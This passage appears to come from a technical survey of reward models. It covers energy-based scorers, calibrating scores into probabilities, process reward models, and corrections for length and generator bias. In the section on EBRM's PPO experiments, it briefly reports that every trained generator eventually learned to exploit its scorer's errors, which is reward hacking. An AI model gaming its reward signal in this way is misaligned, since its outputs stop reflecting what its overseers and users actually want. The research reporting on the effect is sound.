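Let p₊(y|x) be the distribution of correct solutions to problem x in the training data, and p₋(y|x) the distribution of incorrect ones. Suppose that one of solutions A and B is correct and the other is not. The probability that A is the correct one is

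p₊(A|x) · p₋(B|x) / [p₊(A|x) · p₋(B|x) + p₊(B|x) · p₋(A|x)]

The expected loss is lowest when σ of the energy gap equals this probability, which requires

−E(x, y) = log [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)] + a constant for the problem

By Bayes' rule, the logarithm equals the log-odds that y is correct minus the log-odds that a randomly chosen solution to the problem is correct. (Correctness here has to be judged from whatever features the network can detect, since a perfect judge would never be in doubt.)

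The energy gap between two solutions to the same problem is therefore the difference in their log-odds of being correct. If A's energy is 2 lower than B's, A's odds are 7.4 times as high. A's probability of being correct still depends on B's. It is 88% if B's is 50%, but only 7% if B's is 1%.

The loss does not distinguish these cases, because every training pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution, whether the generators solve the problem 98% or 2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues describe an ideal set of energies as one with a cut-off between correct and incorrect solutions that differs from question to question. They leave turning energies into confidence estimates to future work.

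The energy literature suggests a possible explanation for the weak results on unseen generators. Dai and Du show that most methods for training an energy lower the energy of good examples and raise the energy of negative samples, and that the methods differ mainly in where the negative samples come from. If no negative sample falls near a region, training does not correct a mistakenly low energy there. EORM's negative samples are wrong solutions from particular generators, so a new generator's characteristic mistakes may keep a low energy. The same argument applies to any reward model trained on pairs.

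### EBRM: an energy over possible scores

The Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) starts from a finished reward model and tries to correct its scores. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, leave the base model frozen and train a small network f(e, r) on top. Here e is the embedding, the hidden state from which the reward head computes its score, and r is any candidate score. A high f means that r is a plausible score for a response with embedding e, so −f is the energy:

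p(r|e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e)

This normalising constant is far easier to handle than the one for text, because it is an integral over a single number. Lochab and Zhang tried approximating it during training, but the results were unstable or poor, so they used noise-contrastive estimation (NCE).

The training data come from the preference pairs used to train the base model. The researchers scored both responses in each pair with the base model and dropped the pair if the rejected response got the higher score. This removed about 25% of the data. For each remaining response, they kept the embedding and the base model's score.

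Suppose that score is 1.0. The method first adds a small random shift, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, to allow for errors in the base model. The result might be 1.6. It then draws 768 noise scores from a wider normal distribution around 1.0, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and trains f to pick out the 1.6 from all 769 candidates. The probability that the model gives to candidate i is

[exp(f(e, rᵢ)) / p_N(rᵢ)] / Σ [exp(f(e, rⱼ)) / p_N(rⱼ)], over all candidates j

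where p_N is the density of the noise distribution. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that noise scores near 1.0 are more common. Z(e) would appear in every term, so it cancels.

Dai and Du call this the ranking form of NCE. A binary form classifies each sample separately as data or noise, and learns the logarithm of the normalising constant as an extra parameter. That works well for a single distribution, but a conditional model would need a separate constant for every input. The ranking form avoids this problem but never learns the constant.

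To score a new response, EBRM searches for the r with the highest f. If the base score lies between −2 and 2, the search starts at that score. Otherwise, it starts at a random point in that range. Each step moves r in the direction that increases f, and the step size drops to a tenth of its current value whenever a step doesn't increase f. After at most 50 steps, EBRM returns the best r it has found.

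Lochab and Zhang chose the range because most base scores fall inside it. They report a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so about 40% of scores would fall outside the range if the distribution were normal. Because the search starts at a random point, a response can get different scores on two runs unless the search always reaches the same peak.

### Results on a weak and a strong base model

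The main experiments used a base model with 44 million parameters. RMB is a benchmark of harmlessness and helpfulness. Its best-of-N tests require the scorer to rank the best response in a list above all the others. The ensemble averages the scores of three reward models.

| Test | Base model | Ensemble | EBRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness, pairs | 52.14% | 52.41% | 58.11% |
| RMB, harmlessness, best-of-N | 36.75% | 35.48% | 39.39% |
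| RMB, helpfulness, pairs | 48.64% | 48.29% | 52.97% |
| RMB, helpfulness, best-of-N | 33.11% | 31.39% | 33.44% |
| RMB, average | 42.66% | 41.89% | 45.98% |
| RewardBench, chat | 81.01% | 82.96% | 78.21% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 31.03% | 31.69% | 35.53% |
| RewardBench, safety | 40.89% | 41.12% | 42.43% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 67.47% | 64.45% | 68.47% |

The base model is very weak and does worse than guessing on three of the six pairwise tests. On three of RewardBench's four tests, EBRM moves accuracy towards 50%, as adding random noise to the scores would. But noise can't explain the gains on RMB's two pairwise tests, because EBRM ends up above 50% on both.

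EBRM improved a strong base model very little. It raised the RMB average by 2.4 points for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and by 2.5 points for a 2.6-billion-parameter model, but only from 66.69% to 66.86% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

EBRM adds only about 3% to the size of the base model. It took 42.5 seconds to score RewardBench, compared with 21.9 for the base model alone and 64.6 for the ensemble.

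Lochab and Zhang also used each scorer to train a 1.4-billion-parameter generator with PPO for 3,000 steps. A larger, seven-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The generator trained with EBRM reached a higher peak score than the others and began to decline later, although every generator eventually learned to exploit its scorer's errors. Its lead was smaller when a strong KL penalty kept the generators close to their starting point. This larger model had also labelled the original preference pairs, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with people.

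### Learning from the base model's own scores

EBRM is limited by its training data. The reward head turns each embedding into exactly one score, and f learns to predict that score from the embedding. If f fitted the data perfectly, p(r|e) would be a normal curve centred on the base model's score, and the search would return that same score. Dropping a quarter of the pairs doesn't change this, because the remaining scores come from the same reward head.

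Any improvement must then come from an imperfect fit. A small network smooths out details it can't reproduce, and the search may stop early. This can help when the base model's most extreme scores are mistakes. One of the paper's example prompts asks for a speech on why one gender is superior. The base model scored a refusal 7.10 and a compliant speech 10.59. EBRM scored them 6.46 and 0.49, which reverses the order. Both searches must have started at random points between −2 and 2. The 0.49 is still inside that range, so it could be a real peak of f or the result of a search that barely moved.

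Smoothing can't add information about human preferences that the base model lacks. EBRM's training uses the preference labels only to filter out the pairs that the base model ranked differently from the labels. This may be why a good base model, which has fewer erratic scores to smooth, improved so little.

Lochab and Zhang found that p(r|e) had an average variance of 3.14 on a set of chat responses and between 1.18 and 1.86 on harder chat, safety and reasoning responses. They take the higher variance as a sign that preferences about chat are more ambiguous. This interpretation is doubtful because the calculation doesn't include any disagreement between annotators. Training shifts every score by random amounts with the same variance, about 1.2, so a perfect fit would produce that variance everywhere. The extra variance on chat more likely shows that f predicts the base model's scores less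 precisely there.

### What an energy can be compared with

The difference between the energies of two outputs for the same prompt is the logarithm of a probability ratio only if the model was trained to fit probabilities. Dai and Du note that training with a margin does not do this. In the translation example, the order of the energies is informative, but the size of a gap depends on the margin that Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose. They divided the energies by 1,000 before using them as sampling weights during training, so a gap of 10 changed the relative weight of two translations by just 1%.

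Energies can't be compared across prompts, for the same reason as pairwise reward scores: each prompt has its own unknown offset. Here it is log Z(x), as taking logarithms in the definition of p(y|x) shows:

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) + log Z(x)

A language model's probabilities avoid this problem because they add up to 1, so the negative log-probability of a response is an energy with Z(x) = 1. But this energy measures how unlikely the wording is, and it grows with almost every token, so a long, correct proof can have a much higher energy than a short wrong answer.

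Rewards and log-probabilities meet in what Dai and Du call a residual energy, which corrects an existing distribution instead of defining one from scratch. The ideal generator in RLHF, familiar from the derivation of DPO, has this form. Up to an offset, its energy is

E(x, y) = −log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

The reward is only one of the energy's two terms. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to response A and −45 to response B, and their rewards are 1 and 2. With β = 0.1, the energies are 30 for A and 25 for B, so the ideal generator is more likely to produce B. With β = 1, the energies are 39 and 43, so it is more likely to produce A, even though B still has the higher reward. Adding a reward to a log-probability requires choosing β, and that choice can change which response has the lower energy.

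When developers add the energies of two separately trained scorers to find a response that satisfies both, they have to choose how to weight each scorer, because the energies have no common scale. Offsets don't affect the ranking of responses to a prompt, since they shift all of their energies equally.

Offsets do matter when a response only needs to satisfy one of the two scorers. The usual formula for this is

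E_either = −log(exp(−E₁) + exp(−E₂))

Suppose two scorers assign energies of 1 and 5 to text A, and 4 and 3 to text B, where lower energy is better. The formula −log(e^(−E₁) + e^(−E₂)) gives 0.98 for A and 2.69 for B, so A ranks first. If we add 3 to all of the first scorer's energies, the results become 3.69 for A and 2.98 for B, so B ranks first. With a plain sum, A ranks first in both cases.

EBRM's f supports even fewer valid comparisons. Its normalising constant Z(e) depends on the embedding e, so it differs between two responses to the same prompt. The values of f show which of two candidate scores is more plausible for one response, but not which of two responses has the more certain score. A developer could make the second comparison by also computing Z(e) numerically over a grid of scores. The final score r is still in the base model's units and keeps any offsets the base model had.

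## Calibrating scores into probabilities

A developer can turn a reward score, an energy or a judge's rating into a probability by fitting a conversion to labelled examples. The labels must match the event whose probability the developer wants.

For a chatbot's answer to a mathematics question, the event being predicted might be that a reader prefers the answer to one particular alternative, or that the answer is correct. If the answer is half-written, the event might be that the generator will finish it correctly. These probabilities can differ widely. For example, a wrong answer may have a 90% chance of being preferred to an even worse one. The labels for preference come from preference votes, those for correctness come from an answer key, and those for eventual success come from having the generator continue the answer repeatedly.

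In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to read two solutions to a problem and rate each from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to be correct. Training converts a rating v into a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v and gives a reward of log p if the solution is correct and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. For chances of correctness between 10% and 90%, the expected reward is highest when p equals the true chance. A rating of 8 therefore means a 74% chance, not 80%. The paper calls the ratings calibrated because the gap between the ratings of correct and incorrect solutions grew. That shows the judge can tell them apart, but not that its probabilities match how often solutions are correct.

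### Two measures of error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares predictions with observed frequencies. It sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |average prediction in the bin − observed frequency in the bin|

The Brier score is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

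Suppose a generator writes 100 answers and 50 are correct. One scorer predicts 0.5 for every answer. Its ECE is 0, even though it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A second scorer predicts 0.8 for 50 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.2 for the rest, of which 5 are correct. Its ECE is 0.1 because its predictions are too close to 0.5 in both bins. The Brier score ranks the scorers more sensibly, with 0.25 for the first and 0.10 for the second (lower is better). For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but judges scorers by the Brier score and a similar measure based on logarithms.

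Even a perfectly calibrated scorer usually has a Brier score above zero. If every answer has a 50% chance of being correct, no scorer can get below 0.25. This makes Brier scores from different test sets hard to compare.

### Three ways to fit the conversion

The standard methods leave the scorer unchanged and fit a conversion on labelled examples that the scorer did not train on.

Temperature scaling starts from a predicted probability and divides its log-odds by a number T:

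calibrated probability = σ(log-odds / T)

T is the only fitted parameter, and the developer picks the value with the lowest error on the labelled examples. With T = 2, a prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The predictions stay in the same order, and each one stays on the same side of 0.5. Temperature scaling can therefore make a scorer less extreme, but it can't correct one that outputs 0.9 when the true frequency is 0.3.

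Platt scaling accepts any score s, including a raw reward:

calibrated probability = σ(a · s + b)

Logistic regression finds a and b, and the probabilities keep the order of the scores as long as a is positive. Raw rewards need b because their zero point is arbitrary. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied σ directly to the scores of a public reward model, they got a predicted probability of 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. About a hundred labels were enough to calibrate their own scorer because there are only two parameters to fit.

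Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never falls, without using a fixed formula. For example, six responses in order of increasing score might have labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second response is correct and the third is wrong, which breaks the rising order, so the method merges them and gives both their average, 0.5. The fourth is wrong too, so it joins the group and the average drops to 1/3. The final predictions are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

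Isotonic regression has not reversed the order of any pair, but it has tied three responses that had different scores. Its prediction of 0 at the low end is based on one label and its prediction of 1 at the high end on two, which is why it needs more data than Platt scaling. Its predictions on the labelled set always have the same average as the labels, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses this property to compare whole systems.

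Studies disagree about which method works best. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which tested language models on mathematics questions, isotonic regression often reduced ECE the most. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found larger reductions with Platt scaling and with beta calibration, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes as a three-parameter generalisation of Platt scaling. Both methods often cut the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but largely by moving the predictions into a narrow range around the overall frequency, much like the constant scorer above. Their Brier scores remained high.

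### WildReward and the size of the gap

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to convert scores into probabilities for preferences. The paper's scorer, WildReward, was trained on 186,000 chatbot replies. A language model had sorted the users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, and WildReward's score is the expected level, from 1 to 4.

For the test they used pairs from the "Normal" part of RM-Bench. On half of the data they fitted

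confidence = σ(a · score gap + b)

and on the other half they measured an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. The confidence is the estimated chance that the scorer has ordered the pair correctly. (The gap has to enter as a size without a sign, since the sign of "better minus worse" would give the answer away.)

The low ECE proves little by itself, because WildReward orders 77% or 78% of these pairs correctly, depending on the model's size, and could have achieved a similar ECE by assigning that probability to every pair. More convincingly, when Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half remained and accuracy rose to 87%. Accuracy on the discarded half must then have been below 70%, so a larger gap does indicate that the ordering is more likely to be correct. But both halves came from one benchmark, so the test doesn't show whether the same a and b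 would suit other prompts.

### Process reward models overestimate success

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) examines the probability that a half-written solution will end correctly. Six generators each wrote eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from the end of every step. The paper compares the observed success rates with the scores of process reward models, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

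The table shows the ECE before and after their correction, and each generator's accuracy when it answers once. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME is a harder competition, with 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Generator | MATH500, accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AIME, accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
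| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the original error was overestimation. Park and colleagues report that the overestimation was worse for weak generators and hard problems. The table shows this for hard problems, and for weak generators on MATH500. On AIME, though, the weakest generator had the smallest error and the strongest had the largest, probably because each generator was scored on its own solutions, and a strong generator's failed attempts look more convincing.

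One cause of overestimation is that the scorer doesn't know which generator will continue the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − q_now = (score − q_train) + (q_train − q_now)

Here q_train is the success rate of the generator whose continuations supplied the training labels, and q_now is the success rate of the generator in use. If the score is 0.75, q_train is 0.70 and q_now is 0.40, then 0.05 of the error comes from the scorer and 0.30 from the change of generator. In their tests on mathematics problems with images, the errors centred on zero on familiar problems with the original generator, but shifted upwards with a weaker generator.

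A mismatch of events probably adds to the error, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B learned to judge whether steps are correct, not whether the generator will succeed.

Park and colleagues tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed success rate in its bin. These helped with weak generators on MATH500, where nearly every score was too high, but worked poorly on AIME. All three convert a given score to the same probability on every problem. If a score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of success on an easy problem and a 10% chance on a hard one, no such conversion can be right for both.

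### Quantile regression

Their alternative fine-tunes the scorer itself, so the correction can depend on the question and on how far the solution has progressed. The calibration data came from 500 problems in the MATH training set. The modified scorer predicts three quantiles of the success rate instead of a single value. The true success rate should fall below the 10% quantile, for example, only 10% of the time.

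For a quantile level β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss, while one that is 0.2 too low adds only 0.02, so the scorer learns to make cautious estimates. With β = 0.5, the two errors add the same amount and the best prediction is the median, which the researchers used for the ECE figures in the table.

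On AIME, a scorer that always predicted 0 should have about as low an ECE as the new scorer, because its ECE would equal the average success rate, which should be close to the low accuracies in the table. The ECE alone therefore doesn't show that the new scorer can tell one AIME problem from another. However, the new scorer did learn to recognise AIME problems as hard after training only on MATH, which a fixed conversion of the old scores could not do.

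### Turning a probability into a number of samples

Calibration matters when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For the chance of at least one success to reach C, this must be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. For a 95% chance of one correct answer, a true p of 0.3 needs 9 samples. If the scorer reports 0.7, the formula gives 3, and the real chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or only 66%. Even when a correct answer is among the samples, the system still has to pick it out.

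Park and colleagues tested this rule with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64 samples. With the uncalibrated scorer, the rule requested an average of 1.04 samples per problem on MATH500 for each of the six generators. The scorer's input at that point was only the question, so there were no solution steps that could be wrong. Llama-3.2-1B got 22.8% of the problems right, compared with 47.6% when it always used 64 samples. With the calibrated 10% quantile, it got 46.2% right using 64% as many samples. Qwen-2.5-7B got 83.7% right with the calibrated quantile and 23% as many samples, compared with 85.4% for the full 64. With calibration, the rule also used about four times as many samples on the hardest MATH500 problems as on the easiest, so the calibrated scores distinguish between problems on that benchmark.

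We need the cautious quantile because even a correct average leads to too few samples. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average is 0.3, so the formula gives 9 samples. At least one succeeds 61% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the overall success rate is 81% instead of 95%. Reaching 95% would take 22 samples.

### Conditional optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes two weaknesses of quantile regression. It predicts quantiles only at levels chosen before training, and it learns each level separately, so the 60% quantile can be lower than the 50% quantile.

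Ma and colleagues' method, from May 2026, learns the whole curve of quantiles at once. It uses optimal transport, the problem of turning one probability distribution into another while moving as little probability as possible over as short a distance as possible. For distributions over a single number, the best solution preserves order, so it moves the lowest tenth of one distribution to the lowest tenth of the other, and so on up. The mapping therefore gives the quantiles of the target distribution. Ma and colleagues build their networks so that the mapping can only rise, and feed in the process reward model's hidden state so that each partial solution gets its own curve. The system can then average the chance of success over the whole curve when choosing N, as in the calculation that gave 22 samples.

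With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the method reduced ECE by an average of 69.5% on MATH500 and 51.6% on AIME. Their version of quantile regression achieved 47.1% and 25.2%. That version used a single linear layer on fixed hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted the network below, so this is not a direct test against the earlier method. The MATH500 figures also include problems used for training. On AIME, where all the problems were new, the remaining ECE was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six generators. (Their uncorrected errors are also much higher than those of Park and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't belong in one table.)

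The method depends heavily on the original scorer. With Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, the method made ECE on AIME 48% worse on average. For R1-Llama-8B, ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.54. Ma and colleagues conclude that the quality of the calibration depends on how well the original scorer ranks outputs.

Qiao and colleagues instead combine several process reward models. They give more weight to those that best fit held-out success rates, then shift weight towards the lower predictions. This shift counters overestimation, but it lowers the estimate by the same rule whether the current generator is weaker or stronger than the one used to produce the labels.

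### What recalibration does to rankings

Converting scores to probabilities with a strictly increasing function cannot improve a single scorer's ranking, because it preserves the order of the scores. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of all seven models' forecasts, by a factor of up to 10.9, but barely changed how well the forecasts ranked outcomes.

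Fine-tuning can improve or damage a ranking because it can give different new scores to two texts that had the same old score. Park and colleagues avoided the risk of damage by using the calibrated scores to choose the number of samples, N, and the original scores to choose among them.

An increasing conversion can also change which text wins when several scorers are averaged. Suppose scorer 1 gives A 0.95 and B 0.80, and scorer 2 gives A 0.40 and B 0.50. The averages are 0.675 and 0.65, so A wins. If scorer 1 is overconfident and temperature scaling with T = 5 corrects it, its scores become about 0.64 for A and 0.57 for B. The averages are then about 0.52 and 0.53, so B wins.

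| | Scorer 1, original | Scorer 1, T = 5 | Scorer 2 | Average, original | Average, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

B now wins, although each scorer still ranks A and B in the same order as before. The correction reduced scorer 1's margin for A from 0.15 to 0.07, which is smaller than scorer 2's margin for B.

### Calibration that differs between prompts

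Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, describe the relation between score and correctness with a separate curve for each prompt x:

h_x(r) = probability that a response with score r is correct

A single Platt or isotonic fit replaces all of these curves with one. Suppose a score of 1 means a 50% chance of being correct on chemistry questions and 88% on history questions. If chemistry and history questions are equally common at that score, the fit will give 69%. The pooled ECE can be zero even though the probability is wrong for every question, and a cut-off of 60% would accept the chemistry answers despite their 50% chance of being correct.

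Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how well a calibration fitted on one subject works on others. Their company's scorer is a language model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer that predicts "correct" or "incorrect". They compared it with a judge built on the same base model, whose prediction is taken from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. For both, they fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to MATH problems and applied it unchanged to the other subjects. The table gives the ECE.

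| Test | Company's scorer, raw | With MATH fit | Judge, raw | With MATH fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

On all four tests, the fit helped the company's scorer and hurt the judge. Even the better scorer remained overconfident on code, where only 74% of the programs it originally scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered its ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

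A change in difficulty can also make the fit inaccurate within one subject. When the researchers trained a small generator only on problems that it mostly failed, the scorer's average prediction was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. In the data used for the fit, 36% were correct. By Bayes' rule, this drop in the share of correct answers would alone require lowering the log-odds of every prediction by about 1, so a reported 50% should have been 27%.

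*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a calibration fit will also go out of date as reinforcement learning changes the generator. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not see this in a run on problems of mixed difficulty. The average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, but the run lasted only 100 steps.

The scores of other responses to the same prompt can help adjust for the prompt's effect on a score. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) scores the separate claims in a multiple-choice question, then adds each score's rank and its distance from the question's average to the inputs of a logistic regression. A score of 0.86 can then give different probabilities depending on whether the other scores are near 0.9 or near 0.2.

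Training on absolute labels may also make the curves more alike. Peng and colleagues took 948 replies to different prompts and measured how often a reply that pleased its user outscored one that didn't. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on pairs. However, the same automatic procedure had produced both the labels in this test and WildReward's training data, which gave WildReward an advantage.

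Dughmi and colleagues avoid calibration when a program can check the answers but each check takes substantial resources. Their method, ADAP, assumes only that, for a given prompt, a response with a higher score is never less likely to be correct. It generates some responses, checks those with the highest scores and, if none passes, continues with more responses and more checks.

In tests on problems for which at least one of 512 samples was correct, ADAP solved every problem. The tests measured effort in samples, counting each check as ten. With the same average effort, the best fixed numbers of samples and checks succeeded in 74% of trials on mathematics and 88% on code. The assumption about scores held much better for code, where correct programs tended to outscore incorrect ones on 96% of the problems, than for mathematics, where correct answers tended to do so on only 70%. ADAP needed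 an average of 155 checks per problem for mathematics and 61 for code.

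## Score shifts caused by length, authorship and selection

Offsets cancel when a scorer compares two responses to the same prompt, but a bonus for some feature of the response does not. A scorer may add points for length, for a particular generator's habits or for a confident tone. The score is then

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(c)

where q is the part that tracks quality, c is the feature and b(c) is the bonus for it. The score gap between responses A and B becomes

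r(x, A) − r(x, B) = [q(x, A) − q(x, B)] + [b(c_A) − b(c_B)]

When two generators are compared, the bonuses in their scores cancel only if they are equal, and adding test prompts doesn't remove the error. If one generator's answers are always 1,000 characters longer than the other's, and the scorer adds half a point per 1,000 characters, the system-level difference is off by half a point whether the test uses ten prompts or ten thousand.

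### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the length bonus from the scores, without new labels or training. They predict the score gap between two responses, A and B, from their lengths alone. The simplest prediction is the average score of responses about as long as A, minus the average score of responses about as long as B. They subtract this from the observed gap to get the corrected gap.

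Suppose A has 2,000 characters and scores 3.0, while B has 800 characters and scores 2.6. If responses near 2,000 characters average 2.5 and those near 800 average 1.7, length alone predicts a lead of 0.8 for A. The actual lead is 0.4, so the corrected gap is −0.4 and B wins. (Huang and colleagues call this calibration, but the result is still a raw score and not a probability.)

The window around each length must be narrow enough for the bonus to be nearly constant inside it, but wide enough to contain many responses. Locally weighted regression eases this tradeoff. For each length, it takes a fixed fraction of the responses, those closest in length, and fits a straight line to their scores. The line's value at that length is the expected score. A response's weight falls with its distance from that length, to 0.67 halfway to the edge of the window and zero at the edge. The method then refits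 the line several times, giving less weight to responses whose scores are far from it, so that a few outliers have little effect.

Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models and measured the change in their RewardBench scores in points. A common alternative is a flat penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character.

| Correction | Average change | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
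| Flat penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local average | +2.29 | +8.34 | −2.73 |
| Locally weighted regression | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Flat penalty, then regression | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

Part of this gain comes from the benchmark. Always choosing the shorter response is right on 60% of RewardBench pairs, so shifting a scorer towards shorter responses tends to help. The regression's best average gain, 3.14 points, came from subtracting more than the full estimated bonus (1.4 times as much).

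The test on whole generators is more convincing. Eight reward models ranked 184 language models by their answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. After the regression, telling a generator to be brief or wordy changed its win rate much less, with a measure of this sensitivity falling from 21–38% to 9–12%. All eight rankings also moved closer to a length-adjusted version of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Six moved closer to the ordinary Arena ranking, but two moved further from it, one of them dropping from a correlation of 0.87 to 0.82. The correction may therefore remove some of what human voters like.

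The flat penalty of 0.001 per character left one reward model's ranking unchanged but cut another's correlation with the Arena from 0.91 to 0.64, because the same penalty can be trivial on one model's scale and large on another's.

### When the longer answer is better

The main objection to the method is that it assumes quality doesn't depend on length, when longer answers are sometimes better. If long answers are more thorough, the local average includes that extra quality and the correction subtracts it. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for particular kinds of prompt, and let the user choose what fraction of the estimated bonus to subtract. But choosing the fraction requires knowing how length relates to quality, which the user can't learn from the scores.

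Controlled edits can reveal length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded some answers with filler and cut others short. A judge that rewards only length should prefer the padded version to the original, and the original to the shortened one. A judge that rewards quality should also prefer the original to the shortened version, but should not favour the padded one. Three of the five judges favoured padding (+0.24 to +0.44, where 0 is indifference), but also picked the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded answers (−0.12) and picked the complete answer 96% of the time.

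The direction of length bias has also changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words, wordier correct versions of about 477 words, and wrong answers of about 184 words. An older model gave wordier answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, gave them lower scores, and so scored the wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was wordy.

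Their remedy modifies the hidden state h. They average the hidden states of wordy correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction p. The scorer then uses h − (p · h)p in place of h. With an ordinary reward head, this has the same effect as removing the component along p from the weights w.

In best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts, the remedy cut the average within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. It did better than Huang and colleagues' correction, probably because theirs pools all prompts. If coding prompts have both long answers and a high offset, pooling makes the offset look like an effect of length, and their correction then penalises the longer of two answers to the same coding prompt.

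Process reward models also have a length bias. *CoLD* (2025) combines a length penalty on each step's score with a small trained model that estimates how much padded phrasing raises the score.

### Generators that score above their human votes

Scorers can also favour particular generators. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the role-play scorer ChARM) compared reward models' average scores for various generators with the generators' Chatbot Arena ratings. The two mostly agreed, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model tuned on preference data, sometimes outscored models with much higher Arena ratings.

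Arena ratings use the Elo scale from chess, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected win rate:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_B − Elo_A)/400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with 400 points equal to 2.3 in log-odds. Gemma's rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1273, so Gemma should beat GPT-4o-mini 42% of the time. Scores from the reward model Skywork implied a win rate of about 79% for Gemma.

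CHARM adds a constant Δ to all of Gemma's scores. It chooses Δ so that the average of σ(Gemma's score + Δ − GPT-4o-mini's score), over 20,000 prompts, equals Gemma's win rate against GPT-4o-mini in the Arena. If Δ is −2, the original score of Gemma's response must be more than 2 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's for it to count as better. Unlike an offset added to both scores, Δ can change which response wins. CHARM then relabels the pairs using the adjusted scores and trains the reward model further on the new labels.

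The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench. The mismatch is the difference between the scorer's win rate and the Arena's, divided by the largest possible difference. The "old labels" column shows a control in which the researchers trained on the same pairs without Δ.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Original | Old labels | CHARM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
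| Mistral | 0.53 | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 0.51 | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

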